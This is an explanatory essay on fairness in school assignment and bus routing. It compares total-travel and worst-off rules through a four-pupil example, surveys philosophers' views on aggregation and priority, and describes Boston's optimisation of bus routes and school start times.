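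None of these tests measures whether a group of pupils gets its share of a service. *Towards Fair and Efficient Public Transportation* (Bullinger, Elkind and Latifian, 2025) gives an example with six travellers and a road that has seven possible places for stops but can have only six stops. Two of the travellers want to ride from one end to the other. The plan with the lowest total cost leaves out the stop where they start, although they are a third of the travellers and need only two of the six stops. The paper proves that in such cases no plan can both minimise the total cost and give every large enough group this kind of representation.

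### Comparing one pupil's burden with another's

If an authority uses minutes to measure the burden of a journey, it makes assumptions about how one pupil's burden compares with another's, even though a minute is the same length for everyone. It could compare changes, such as whether it is worse for Ana to travel 15 minutes more or for Cem to travel 10 minutes more. Or it could compare levels, such as whether Cem, who travels 35 minutes, is worse off than Ana, who travels 20.

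The sum requires comparing only changes in how hard the children's journeys are. Suppose Ana injures a knee, which makes every journey as hard for Ana as a journey 20 minutes longer would be for the others. Every plan's total rises by 20, so the average rule still selects Ana–Ben. Leximin switches from Ben–Cem to Ana–Cem because Ana's journey to South now counts as 40 minutes, which is more than Cem's journey to North.

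Leximin requires only comparisons of levels. If the burden of a journey grows with the square of its length in the same way for everyone, the order from worst-off to best-off stays the same and leximin still selects Ben–Cem. The rule that minimises the total burden, however, switches from Ana–Ben to Ben–Cem.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that these differences almost define the two rules. Their theorems concern welfare, which for a journey is the burden with a minus sign. They start from three conditions:

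- The ranking of two plans depends only on how people fare under those two plans.
- If a plan is worse for nobody and better for somebody, it ranks higher.
- Swapping people's names makes no difference.

A rule that meets these three conditions and uses only comparisons of changes must be the sum. If it uses only comparisons of levels, the conditions allow more than one rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers narrow these to leximin by also requiring that unaffected people not influence the ranking and that the rule not be leximax, which puts the best-off first.

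The main step in the leximin proof explains why the rule is so strict. A rule without information about the size of changes can't distinguish a gain of one minute from a gain of an hour. So when two people have opposed interests and one is worse off than the other under both plans, the rule has to always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off person. Excluding leximax rules out the second option. The choice between Ana–Ben and Ben–Cem is such a case, because only Ana and Cem are affected and Cem has the longer journey under both plans. Leximin would send Cem to North even if this saved Cem one second and added 15 minutes to Ana's journey.

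An authority with a table of travel times can compare both levels and changes, so it need not discard either. Maskin (1978) studied this case in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*. He kept the three conditions and the one about unaffected people, and added continuity, meaning that very small changes in welfare should not cause abrupt changes in the ranking. The sum is again the only rule that meets all the conditions.

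Leximin fails the continuity condition. Suppose one plan gives four pupils journeys of 35, 5, 5 and 5 minutes, and another gives them 34 minutes 59 seconds, 30 minutes, 30 minutes and 30 minutes. Leximin favours the second plan because its longest journey is one second shorter, a difference far smaller than the error in any travel-time estimate. If the longest journeys were equal, it would favour the first. The sum fails a different condition, which Maskin calls equity. In a two-person conflict like Ana and Cem's, equity requires that the ranking not go against the person who is worse off under both plans.

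Maskin's theorem excludes sums of powers, even though they satisfy continuity and take no account of unaffected pupils, because he also requires the ranking to stay the same if everybody's welfare changes by the same amount. The ten-minute wait broke this condition when p was 1.4. Maskin mentions a possible objection by the economist Amartya Sen, that there may be a special level of welfare below which misery dominates. Somebody who believes that journeys have such a level can reject the condition and use a curved measure. The theorem can't settle whether such a level exists, or the moral question of whether the worse-off should have priority at all.

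### The price of fairness

A rule that protects the worst-off usually raises the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure this loss as

(highest possible sum of benefits − sum under the fair rule) / highest possible sum

and work out how large it can get. They assume that the best outcome each person could have is equally good for all of them, and that the planner can choose any mixture of the available outcomes. Under these conditions, max-min fairness, which raises the lowest benefit as far as possible, costs at most

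1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

of the total among n people. This is 11 per cent for two people and 67 per cent for ten. Proportional fairness is a milder rule, which accepts an outcome if any move away from it would bring people percentage losses at least as large, in total, as the percentage gains. Its maximum price is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or about 9 per cent for two people and 47 per cent for ten.

These bounds describe worst cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller. They also don't apply directly to school places, because a child can't attend a mixture of two schools. For the four pupils, moving from Ana–Ben to Ben–Cem adds 5 minutes to a total of 70, or 7 per cent. If the longest-journey rule returns Cem–Dia instead, the increase is 30 minutes, or 43 per cent. The additional 25 minutes don't shorten the longest journey, and a tie-break would avoid them. The percentage also depends on how benefit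 is measured. If the benefit of a plan to each pupil is 60 minutes minus the journey, moving to Ben–Cem reduces the total benefit from 170 to 165, a loss of 3 per cent. An authority that wants to explain its choice to parents would do better to report the extra minutes.

Larger test problems show the same pattern. In some of those in *Extended p-median problems for balancing service efficiency and equality* (2023), a slight increase in travel distance at the start of the trade-off curve greatly reduced the spread of distances. Most solutions that minimised the longest distance were not on or near the curve, so other solutions could improve the average without increasing the spread, or reduce the spread without raising the average.

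A separate fairness measure may get worse even when a fair objective improves. Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, simulated a truck that delivers food to several sites without knowing how much each one will need. They tested two versions of an objective that maximises the lowest share of demand met at any site. As a separate measure of fairness, they used the gap between the highest and lowest shares. As the food on the truck rose from 10 to 60 per cent of average demand, both versions of the objective improved, but the gap widened to 25 percentage points within a single delivery round and to 7 points between the sites' long-run averages.

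In this comparison the objective improved because there was more food, so the result doesn't mean that aiming to help the worst-off site is counterproductive. When the supply stayed fixed, planning the route and the portions together narrowed the gaps by up to 10 per cent compared with a simple sharing rule on a badly chosen route, but raised the objective by at most 2 per cent. Of the two versions of the objective, one did better on the gap within each round and the other on the gap between long-run averages.

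The same mismatch can arise with school journeys. Suppose a district replaces Cem–Dia with Ben–Cem, and Cem's bus also becomes a minute faster. The longest journey falls from 35 minutes to 34. The shortest falls from 15 to 10, so the gap between them grows from 20 minutes to 24. A district that had promised to reduce that gap would have to report a failure, even though three of the four pupils now have shorter journeys and Ana's is unchanged.

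## Should many small savings outweigh one long journey?

A formula can rank plans only after someone has decided how much a long journey should count. Philosophers have argued about that kind of decision for decades, mostly using examples about headaches, lost limbs and deaths. Their arguments also apply to school journeys, but are sometimes weaker there because an hour on a bus is much less serious than losing a limb.

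Two choices help to compare their views. The first, the swap, replaces the plan Ana–Ben with Ben–Cem, so Ana travels 20 minutes instead of 5, and Cem travels 35 instead of 45. In the second, the shortcut, a district drops a detour from its bus routes. This saves a thousand pupils one minute each way, but another pupil, Fay, who relied on the detour, now travels 90 minutes instead of 30. Over a school year of 180 days, the thousand pupils gain six hours each, or 6,000 in all, and Fay loses 360.

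### Two reasons to give long journeys more weight

Someone who supports the swap may believe that the last ten minutes of a 45-minute journey harm a child more than fifteen extra minutes harm a child who lives close by. This is an empirical claim, and the New York study of bus rides gives it only weak support. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, can accept the claim and still give everyone's harm the same weight, but would no longer assume that minutes measure harm properly.

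Another supporter may admit that Ana loses more than Cem gains, and still want the swap because Cem is worse off. This is a moral claim, and better data on attendance or sleep can't show how much more a harm matters when it falls on somebody who already has a hard time.

The two reasons can also combine to change the result. Suppose the harm of a journey grows with its length to the power 1.2. Adding up the harm still favours Ana–Ben. The result is the same if every minute does equal harm but the authority gives priority to the worse-off by raising each pupil's harm to the power 1.2 before adding. If both apply, the powers multiply to 1.44, and the total favours Ben–Cem instead. An authority that uses a single exponent should therefore know how much of it rests on evidence, because it should revise that part when the evidence changes.

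### The argument for the total

The simplest argument for the average rule has two premises: a loss matters equally whoever suffers it, and the best plan is the one with the smallest total loss. If we measure losses in minutes, these premises imply that we should reject the swap, which adds 5 minutes to the total, and accept the shortcut, which saves 940 each way.

Few people dispute the first premise outright, though they disagree about what equal treatment requires. The second is harder to defend, because nobody experiences the sum. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from assumptions about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the argument with very little mathematics. It assumes that

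- the value of a gamble, both for each person and morally, is the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities
- a gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is morally better, and one that is equally good for everybody is equally good.

Suppose a coin decides whether Ana and Cem get short journeys. In one arrangement, heads gives both of them a short journey and tails gives neither of them one. In another, heads gives one to Ana alone and tails gives one to Cem alone. Each pupil has an even chance either way, so the arrangements are equally good. If V is moral value and V(neither) is 0, then

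½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(Ana alone) + ½ V(Cem alone)

and so V(both) = V(Ana alone) + V(Cem alone). The addition comes from the way probabilities combine.

An egalitarian can object that the arrangement where both pupils win or both lose is better, because neither ever ends up behind the other. Some philosophers therefore accept the second assumption only when there is no uncertainty. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that this objection gives moral weight to a difference that matters to neither pupil, at least when each cares only about their own journey.

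Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities Harsanyi adds up come from choices between gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. If utility rises with the square root of well-being, total utility is higher when two people have five units of well-being each than when one has ten and the other has none, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise here, but argue that the theorem still matters because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk.

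A parent can apply this to the swap by imagining that their child has an even chance of being Ana or Cem. Under Ana–Ben, the child's journey would take either 5 or 45 minutes, an average of 25. Under Ben–Cem, it would take either 20 or 35 minutes, an average of 27.5. If the parent would choose the Ben–Cem gamble for the child's own sake, Harsanyi's argument supports the swap.

To reach the plain total, Harsanyi must assume that people do best to maximise their average well-being, however large the risk. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, since it makes a gamble with equal chances of doubling or losing all one's well-being just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the assumption indirectly. They argue that Harsanyi's premises force everyone to share one attitude to risk and that neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one, but this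 is a weak reason to ignore a parent's caution.

### Rawls and the least advantaged

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued for the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Chen and Hooker trace the max-min rule to it. Applying the principle to journey times would mean accepting the swap and rejecting the shortcut even if a million pupils gained from it.

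Rawls, like Harsanyi, imagines people choosing principles without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi gives them an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to choose the principle with the best average outcome. Rawls doesn't let them use probabilities. He thinks they would guard against the worst position because they have no basis for estimating the odds, the worst outcomes are intolerable, and they care little about gaining more than the minimum they can secure.

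Harsanyi replied in 1975 with an example. Somebody in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. A person who judges each choice only by its worst outcome has to take the dull job.

Rawls had answered this kind of objection a year earlier. He wrote that he didn't mean the principle for small-scale situations, such as how doctors should treat patients or universities their students. He meant it for the basic structure of society, including the constitution, property law and the economy, because these shape people's prospects from birth and nobody can easily leave them. His reasons for caution also apply much better to choosing that structure than to choosing a bus timetable, because the school authority knows every journey and how many pupils have it, and a 45-minute ride is tolerable.

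Rawls identified the least advantaged as the social group with the poorest prospects over a whole life, in terms of income, wealth and similar goods, rather than by a single burden. Cem may live in a villa outside town and not belong to that group. If an assignment system keeps poor children out of good schools, it can affect their life prospects, so a follower of Rawls has a reason to examine who gets into which school. Minimising the longest journey might not help those children at all.

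### Priority for the worse-off

Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) describes the priority view, according to which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike egalitarians, its supporters don't care how people compare with one another. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, whether or not anyone else is lower down.

If journeys stand in for how well off the pupils are, even modest priority for the worse-off supports the swap, since an exponent of 1.35 was enough in the earlier calculation. The shortcut is harder to reject. Suppose each of the thousand pupils goes from 20 minutes to 19. If journey times are squared, their savings total 39,000 and Fay's loss is only 7,200. The exponent has to reach about 3.4 before Fay's loss outweighs the savings, and with enough pupils even that exponent is too low. Anyone who gives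 the worse-off extra but limited weight has to accept that enough one-minute savings can outweigh Fay's hour.

The utilitarian objects that the extra weight makes no sense when only one person is involved. Suppose a pupil can have either an even chance of a 5-minute or 45-minute journey, or a certain journey of 26 minutes. If each minute is equally bad for this pupil, the gamble is slightly better, because it averages 25 minutes. An authority that squares journey times would choose the 26 minutes, making the pupil's prospects worse although there is nobody else to be fair to. A supporter of priority can answer that outcomes are what count, and that a pupil who ends up with 45 minutes has a strong complaint. But then the authority must sometimes choose a plan that gives every pupil worse prospects.

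### Enough is enough

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) argues that everyone should have enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself if some have more. Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) turns this into a rule for conflicts, under which people below a threshold have absolute priority, except where the benefits are trivial, and people above it have none. Crisp points out that we feel no special concern for the rich just because others are richer. Similarly, nobody pities Ben for a 10-minute journey just because Ana's takes 5.

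Whether the swap is justified depends on the threshold for an acceptable journey. If the threshold is an hour, neither pupil needs protection, and Ana–Ben is better because its total is lower. If it is 40 minutes, the swap gives Cem an acceptable journey, and Ana still has one. The shortcut fails under either threshold because it pushes Fay's journey well past it to help pupils whose journeys are already short.

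Under absolute priority, a few pupils just beyond the line can outweigh any number just inside it, so a great deal depends on exactly where the line is. Liam Shields, in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), defends a weaker version, in which the reasons to help people change sharply once they have enough but don't disappear. This version is more plausible near the line, but enough small savings could then outweigh Fay's hour again. Both versions also need an argument for where to draw the line. Frankfurt and Crisp were writing about how people's lives go, and the evidence on bus rides doesn't show how long a tolerable journey can be.

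Chen and Hooker describe formulas that switch between rules differently. One gives priority to the worst-off until this reduces total benefit too much, then switches to maximising the total for some people. Another starts by maximising the total and switches when inequality becomes too great. In each, a single number sets the switching point, and an authority would have to defend it much as Crisp has to defend the threshold.

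### When small claims don't count at all

Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a case that resembles the shortcut. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving very painful electric shocks. To free him at once, rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should, however many people are watching. In his theory, a principle must be one that no individual could reasonably reject, and individuals can't add their complaints together. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

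Not everyone shares the intuition. Chris Bertram (2006) quoted the case in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that year's tournament and wrote that, as an appeal to common convictions, "I think this one fails."

Scanlon accepts some appeals to numbers. Frances Kamm outlined a middle position, often called limited aggregation, and Alex Voorhoeve worked it out in detail. In Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Voorhoeve argues that we should count only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and then satisfy the greatest sum of those claims, weighted by strength.

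Your weaker claim counts against a stranger's stronger one if you could permissibly put yours first when you are as concerned for yourself as morality allows. You may save yourself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 per cent of 532 respondents gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent thought that no number of either harm could outweigh a life, and only 4 per cent thought that enough of either could. Most respondents came from philosophy, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented. The results also do not show what people think about smaller differences, such as a minute against an hour.

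For the shortcut, suppose you can save a stranger an hour's wait by holding a bus door for a minute. Most people would think you should hold it, so your minute doesn't count against Fay's hour, and neither do a thousand such minutes. The answer is less obvious over a whole year, when you would give up six hours to save the stranger 360 hours. The ratio is the same, but some people would call that generous rather than required.

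The principle isn't enough to decide the swap, because we also need to know how much weight Cem's longer journey adds to Cem's claim. Ana's 15 minutes and Cem's 10 are close enough for both claims to count, so the stronger one wins. On Voorhoeve's view, the worst-off person doesn't always have the stronger claim, because a large gain for somebody better off can outweigh a small gain for somebody worse off.

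### Many detours, and other trouble for limited aggregation

Limited aggregation runs into a problem when similar decisions accumulate. Suppose sixty pupils live in Fay's position, each on a different side road. A detour for any one of them adds a minute to each of the thousand other pupils' journeys, and those minutes don't count against the hour that one pupil saves. If the district decides case by case, it will approve all sixty detours, and each of the thousand will travel an hour longer. A supporter can reply that the district should judge the sixty detours as one plan. The plan would save sixty pupils an hour each and add an hour to each of a thousand journeys. All of those hours count, so the district would reject it. That is good advice for a route planner, but it makes the result depend on which decisions are grouped together.

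Barbara Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that rules against adding up harms work only in a few unusual cases, and that they would nearly halt ordinary life if we applied them to everything that puts others at risk.

Alastair Norcross goes further and argues that most of us already let small benefits outweigh deaths. His *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) argues first that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill about five of them. Second, it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a headache for a day, since people accept such a risk when they drive to a shop for painkillers. If both are true, and if "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, one death is better than five million headaches. Norcross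 has also pointed out that lower speed limits would save lives, yet most people accept higher ones in exchange for shorter journeys.

His opponents can reply that drivers take the risk partly for their own benefit, while Jones gets nothing from the football. This distinction matters for buses. Suppose 1,001 families vote on the shortcut before they know which of them will live on the side road. Each family has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing an hour and otherwise saves a minute, for an average gain of 56 seconds. In advance, the shortcut looks better for every family, but once they know where they live, limited aggregation rules it out.

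In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kacper Kowalczyk (2024) notes that a very cautious family could refuse this gamble, and gives a case in which caution doesn't help. One person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. Limited aggregation favours saving B over A and C over B, but it also favours saving A over C, because a finger doesn't count against a life.

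A rescuer in fog must choose between a nearer and a farther island, knowing only that they are equally likely to be A and B, B and C, or C and A, respectively. In each case limited aggregation favours the farther island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island the rescuer heads for, and heading for the farther one adds a stressful delay. The policy that seems right in every possible situation therefore gives everyone worse prospects. Kowalczyk concludes that supporters of limited aggregation must either give up a principle that seems basic to rational choice or choose something worse for everyone.

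These puzzles don't settle Fay's case. Her district isn't uncertain about who will be affected, and it can't tell Fay that the shortcut was a good bet if it knew her address when it chose. The puzzles are a bigger problem for someone writing a general policy years before the families move in.

Another objection is that under limited aggregation, an option that nobody will choose can still affect the decision. Sparing a billion people the loss of a finger might outweigh preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. But if a life is also at stake, the lost fingers no longer count, so the rescuers should help the thousand, even though the one person dies. Voorhoeve compares this with promising a friend your spare room. Before the friend asks to come, you may keep the room empty because you prefer to live alone, rather than give it to an asylum seeker. Once the friend asks, you may no longer keep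 it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The comparison shows that such patterns can be reasonable, but a district would find it awkward to tell two groups of parents that the choice between them depended on a third group that gets nothing.

### Should the numbers count?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) rejects deciding by numbers even when everyone has the same amount to lose. He imagines having a drug that can save either five strangers or one, David, who needs the whole dose. Taurek would flip a coin, and would do the same with fifty people against one. He argues that five deaths are not five times worse for anyone than David's death is for David. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, and many minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

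On this view, nobody gains or loses the 6,000 hours that the shortcut saves in total. But Taurek doesn't support the longest-journey rule either. He says he isn't arguing for sparing one person just because that person's pain is greater.

Part of Taurek's case relies on partiality. If the drug were David's, David could keep it, and Taurek infers that a third party may make the same choice. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, sets out a version of this argument and asks whether we must do the same as the person whose own arm is at stake. A good reason to say no is that David may favour his own life because it is his, which a bystander cannot claim. Likewise, an official who assigns a thousand children to schools may not favour one child's journey as that child's parent may.

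Taurek himself treats public resources differently from private ones. If people jointly own a rescue ship, he does not object to their agreeing in advance to save the greater number, because that policy gives each owner the best chance of being saved. School buses are more like that ship than like a private supply of medicine.

*Save the Five* tries to extend this reasoning to people who never made an agreement. A die roll has placed one of six people on a small island and the other five on a large one, but nobody yet knows who is where. Sending help to the large island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue, while sending it to the small one gives each a one-in-six chance. If we could set each person's chance independently, we should clearly choose the higher one. Making that choice for all six has the same result as saving the five. This is a strong argument for counting equal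 losses. It doesn't show that a thousand one-minute losses outweigh a single one-hour loss, and it is less persuasive once everyone knows who is on which island.

### Lotteries and taking turns

If two pupils have equal claims to the last place at a school, many people would draw lots. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used this intuition against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, flipping a coin and giving the place to one pupil outright are equally good, since either way one of two equally deserving pupils gets it. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the other pupil a fair chance.

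Broome replies that the outcomes are not the same, because losing a fair draw differs from never having had a chance. If unfair treatment is itself a harm, Harsanyi can add it to the sum. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which chances themselves can be good for people. Both replies support breaking ties by lottery, since otherwise a pupil may lose a place because of alphabetical order. A programmer can add a lottery without adding travel minutes by choosing at random among the plans with the best score.

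Near-ties are more difficult. Suppose one of two pupils must travel an hour longer, and choosing one of them would also save a third pupil a minute. If the aim is to minimise total travel time, that minute decides who gets the longer journey. Kamm, who examines tie-breaking in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), has a similar case in which one can save either of two lives, and saving one would also cure a third person's sore throat. Supporters of limited aggregation tend to think that nobody should lose an even chance of survival because of a sore throat, so they would still flip a coin.

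A lottery suits the swap only if Ana and Cem have equally strong claims. If Cem's claim is stronger, a coin toss gives Ana too high a chance of winning. For the shortcut, a draw with one ticket per pupil would give Fay a 1 in 1,001 chance of keeping the detour, hardly better than being outvoted.

Taking turns helps more, because nobody bears the whole loss. If all 1,001 pupils could take turns at the extra hour, one each day, then after 1,001 school days everyone would have gained 1,000 minutes and lost 60 in each direction. Everyone would be better off, so nobody could object on behalf of the worst-off. But the full rotation would take about five and a half school years, and some pupils would leave before they had gained much. More seriously, Fay's journey is long because of where Fay lives, so the others can't take a turn at it.

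Rotation works when the burden comes from the timetable. A bus on a loop can reverse its direction every term, so the children who board first in autumn board last in spring. Ana and Cem could share their burden only by changing schools every year, which would probably harm them more than the longer journey does. If the shortcut saves the district money, paying for a taxi for Fay may be fairer than a lottery or rotation.

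### Is one journey the right unit?

The case for taking turns assumes that a short journey this year can make up for a long one last year. A program that plans each year separately can't take account of that. It may give the same child the longest journey six years running, and its score each year will be no worse than if six different children had taken turns. To prevent this, the authority has to record each child's past journeys and add them up.

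Priority and sufficiency are views about how well off people are, and the length of a child's journey is weak evidence of that. Suppose Cem has a room of their own and a parent who drives them, while Ana looks after a younger brother every afternoon. Ana may then be the worse-off child, so someone who accepts the priority view should perhaps oppose the swap, which adds 15 minutes to her journey. Voorhoeve's examples avoid this difficulty because he stipulates that only health counts and that everyone with the same ailment is equally badly off.

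The authority has reasons to compare children by their journeys alone. It chooses their journeys but doesn't cause most of the other differences between them. It also can't rank whole lives without asking families intrusive questions, and parents would learn which answers helped. These reasons concern competence and privacy, and they don't show that a long ride matters as much for a child with every other advantage as for a child with none. An authority that wants to take account of children's other advantages without judging individual lives can use coarser information, such as the average income of a neighbourhood, though this would treat some rich children as poor and some poor children as rich.

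## Equality between groups of pupils

An authority that can't look into each child's life can still compare groups of children, such as those from rich and poor neighbourhoods. The simplest comparison is the group gap, the difference between the average outcomes of two groups. Let Ana and Ben live in the west of the district, and Cem and Dia in the east. Their journeys, in minutes, are then:

| Pupils at North | West average | East average | Group gap | Total |
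|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 7.5 | 27.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Ben and Cem | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Ana and Cem | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 | 80 |
| Cem and Dia | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 |

A small gap doesn't mean that individual pupils have similar journeys. If the two western pupils travelled 5 and 45 minutes and the two eastern pupils 25 minutes each, the gap would be zero. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows how the two kinds of inequality are related. For two groups of equal size,

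variance of all journeys = average variance within the groups + (gap / 2)²

Under Ana–Ben, the total inequality is 256.25, of which 156.25 is within the groups and 100 is between them. Almost all of the inequality within the groups comes from the difference between Cem and Dia, who both live in the east.

The gap also depends on how the authority groups the pupils. Suppose Ana and Cem are younger than Ben and Dia. Under Cem–Dia, the younger pupils travel 27.5 minutes on average and the older ones 22.5, so the plan has a 5-minute gap between age groups but none between east and west.

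### The levelling-down objection

If the authority minimises the gap between west and east, it will choose Cem–Dia, which is worse than Ben–Cem for Ben and Dia and better for nobody. The average journey gets longer even in the east, which already had the longer journeys.

In his lecture on equality and priority, Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then a disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else is in one way an improvement, although it helps nobody. Many people find this conclusion impossible to believe.

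An egalitarian can answer that equality is only one value among several, so Cem–Dia is better in one respect and still worse overall. This is consistent, but it means that the gap can't be the only objective. The authority has to decide how much extra travel a smaller gap is worth. If a program minimises

total journey + k × gap

it chooses Ben–Cem when k is between 0.4 and 2, and Ana–Cem when k is between 2 and 4. Above 4, it chooses the dominated plan Cem–Dia.

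Others care about gaps because a gap may be evidence that the authority has treated one group unfairly. On this view, the right response is to correct the treatment, which making Ben's journey longer does not do. But 15 minutes of the 20-minute gap under Ana–Ben come from where the pupils and schools are, and only 5 from the assignment, because the lowest average journey that any plan can give is 7.5 minutes for the west and 22.5 for the east. The decision about where to build the schools may itself have been unfair.

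A minimum standard for each group avoids rewarding longer journeys. Suppose the authority requires that neither group's average exceed 25 minutes, and then minimises the total. Ana–Ben breaks this limit. Ben–Cem and Cem–Dia both meet it, and the program chooses Ben–Cem because it has the lowest total of the remaining plans. However, a large gap between the groups can remain even when both are within the limit.

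Wheeler, in a blog post on choosing sites for public services such as Covid testing, proposes minimising

white average + minority average + abs(white average − minority average)

The sum of two numbers plus the difference between them is twice the larger number. The formula is therefore the longest-journey rule applied to group averages instead of individuals. It gives 55 for Ana–Ben, 45 for both Ben–Cem and Ana–Cem, and 50 for Cem–Dia, so it does not select the levelled-down plan.

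But the formula does not penalise lengthening the better-off group's journeys until that group becomes the worse-off one. In Wheeler's example with five sites in Dallas, minimising overall distance gave white residents an average trip of 3.25 miles and minority residents 3.6. With the new formula, the white average rose to 3.5 miles while the minority average fell only slightly. Wheeler thinks this trade-off is probably worth it. A critic of levelling down would count only the slight fall for minority residents as a benefit, and ask whether it justifies the extra quarter of a mile for white residents.

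Another safeguard is to discard dominated plans first and use the gap only to choose among the rest. This rules out Cem–Dia but selects Ana–Cem over Ben–Cem. Both eastern pupils have the same journeys under those two plans, so the gap is smaller under Ana–Cem only because the western average is 2.5 minutes longer. Ana's journey is 15 minutes shorter than under Ben–Cem, but Ben's is 20 minutes longer. The authority has still levelled down the west as a group. It can prevent this by also discarding any plan that, compared with another plan, raises one group's average without lowering the other's. Only Ana–Ben and Ben–Cem pass both tests, and Ben–Cem has the smaller gap.

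### Boston's bus routes

In 2017 Boston tried to reduce citywide inequality between groups of pupils in school start times, which affect how early children have to leave home, although the plan grew out of an attempt to save money on buses.

Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that the district was spending about $2,000 per pupil a year on transport, a tenth of its budget. Ten employees drew the routes by hand. The home-based assignment plan gave families a choice of schools, and some schools had pupils from more than 20 postal districts. The city held a competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the team's routing program, which works in several steps:

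1. It assigns pupils to stops within an acceptable walk from home, weighing the number of stops against the total walking distance.
2. For each school, it builds many possible bus trips, leaving out any that would keep a pupil on board longer than the maximum ride time.
3. It picks trips that together cover every stop, minimising λ × (number of trips) + (total minutes that pupils spend on the bus). A high λ gives fewer but longer trips.
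4. It repeats this with different values of λ, so that each school has several possible sets of trips.
5. It chooses one set for each school so that the whole city needs as few buses as possible, and then draws up a schedule for each bus.

The program keeps several options for each school because the cheapest routes for one school can be expensive for the city. A slightly shorter trip may let the bus reach another school in time for a second run. In simulated districts, keeping two options per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20 per cent.

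In Boston the maximum ride was an hour. The program found a solution with 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes drawn by hand. To make the transition easier, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. That average could hide longer rides for some pupils, but the maximum limited the length of every planned ride.

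### New start times for 125 schools

One bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start an hour apart. Staggered start times therefore save money, but they give some children very early mornings and others late afternoons. A 1990 policy divided Boston's schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were to swap times every five years. The district never enforced the rotation, and most schools kept the times they got in 1990.

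By 2017, elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later. The correlation between a neighbourhood's household income and its average start time was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. According to Route Fifty, 30 per cent of Black pupils and 10 per cent of white pupils started before 8:00, although most parents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. This gap is fairly good evidence of unfair treatment, because the district had a rule for sharing the unpopular times and didn't follow it.

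The district first asked parents and staff to score each possible start time from 1 to 7, and the designers turned the answers into an average satisfaction score for the city. But people disagreed widely even within a single school, and raising the score slightly could require dozens of extra buses. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates. The district decided to pursue broader goals instead: more high-school pupils starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, better times for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings to spend in classrooms. It wanted to achieve all of these equitably.

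The designers' model gives each school one start time and minimises a weighted sum

Σ (priority weight × cost)

with one term for each goal. Each cost depends on the start time of a single school or on the times of a pair of schools. Bus costs involve pairs, because whether two schools can share a bus depends on when both of them start. A group gap fits the same format. If c is the cost of a school's start time, the squared gap is

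(Σ w₁ × c − Σ w₂ × c)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the school's weights in the two groups' averages. A school with 3 per cent of one group's pupils and 1 per cent of the other's would have weights of 0.03 and 0.01. Multiplying out the square leaves only terms for single schools and for pairs, so the program can handle it like any other cost.

Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of combinations with the district and found that Boston could reduce both early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children at little or no cost. The plan the district chose would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The designers initially estimated that it would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design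 Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020), a later paper written with district officials, reports a saving of $12 million a year.

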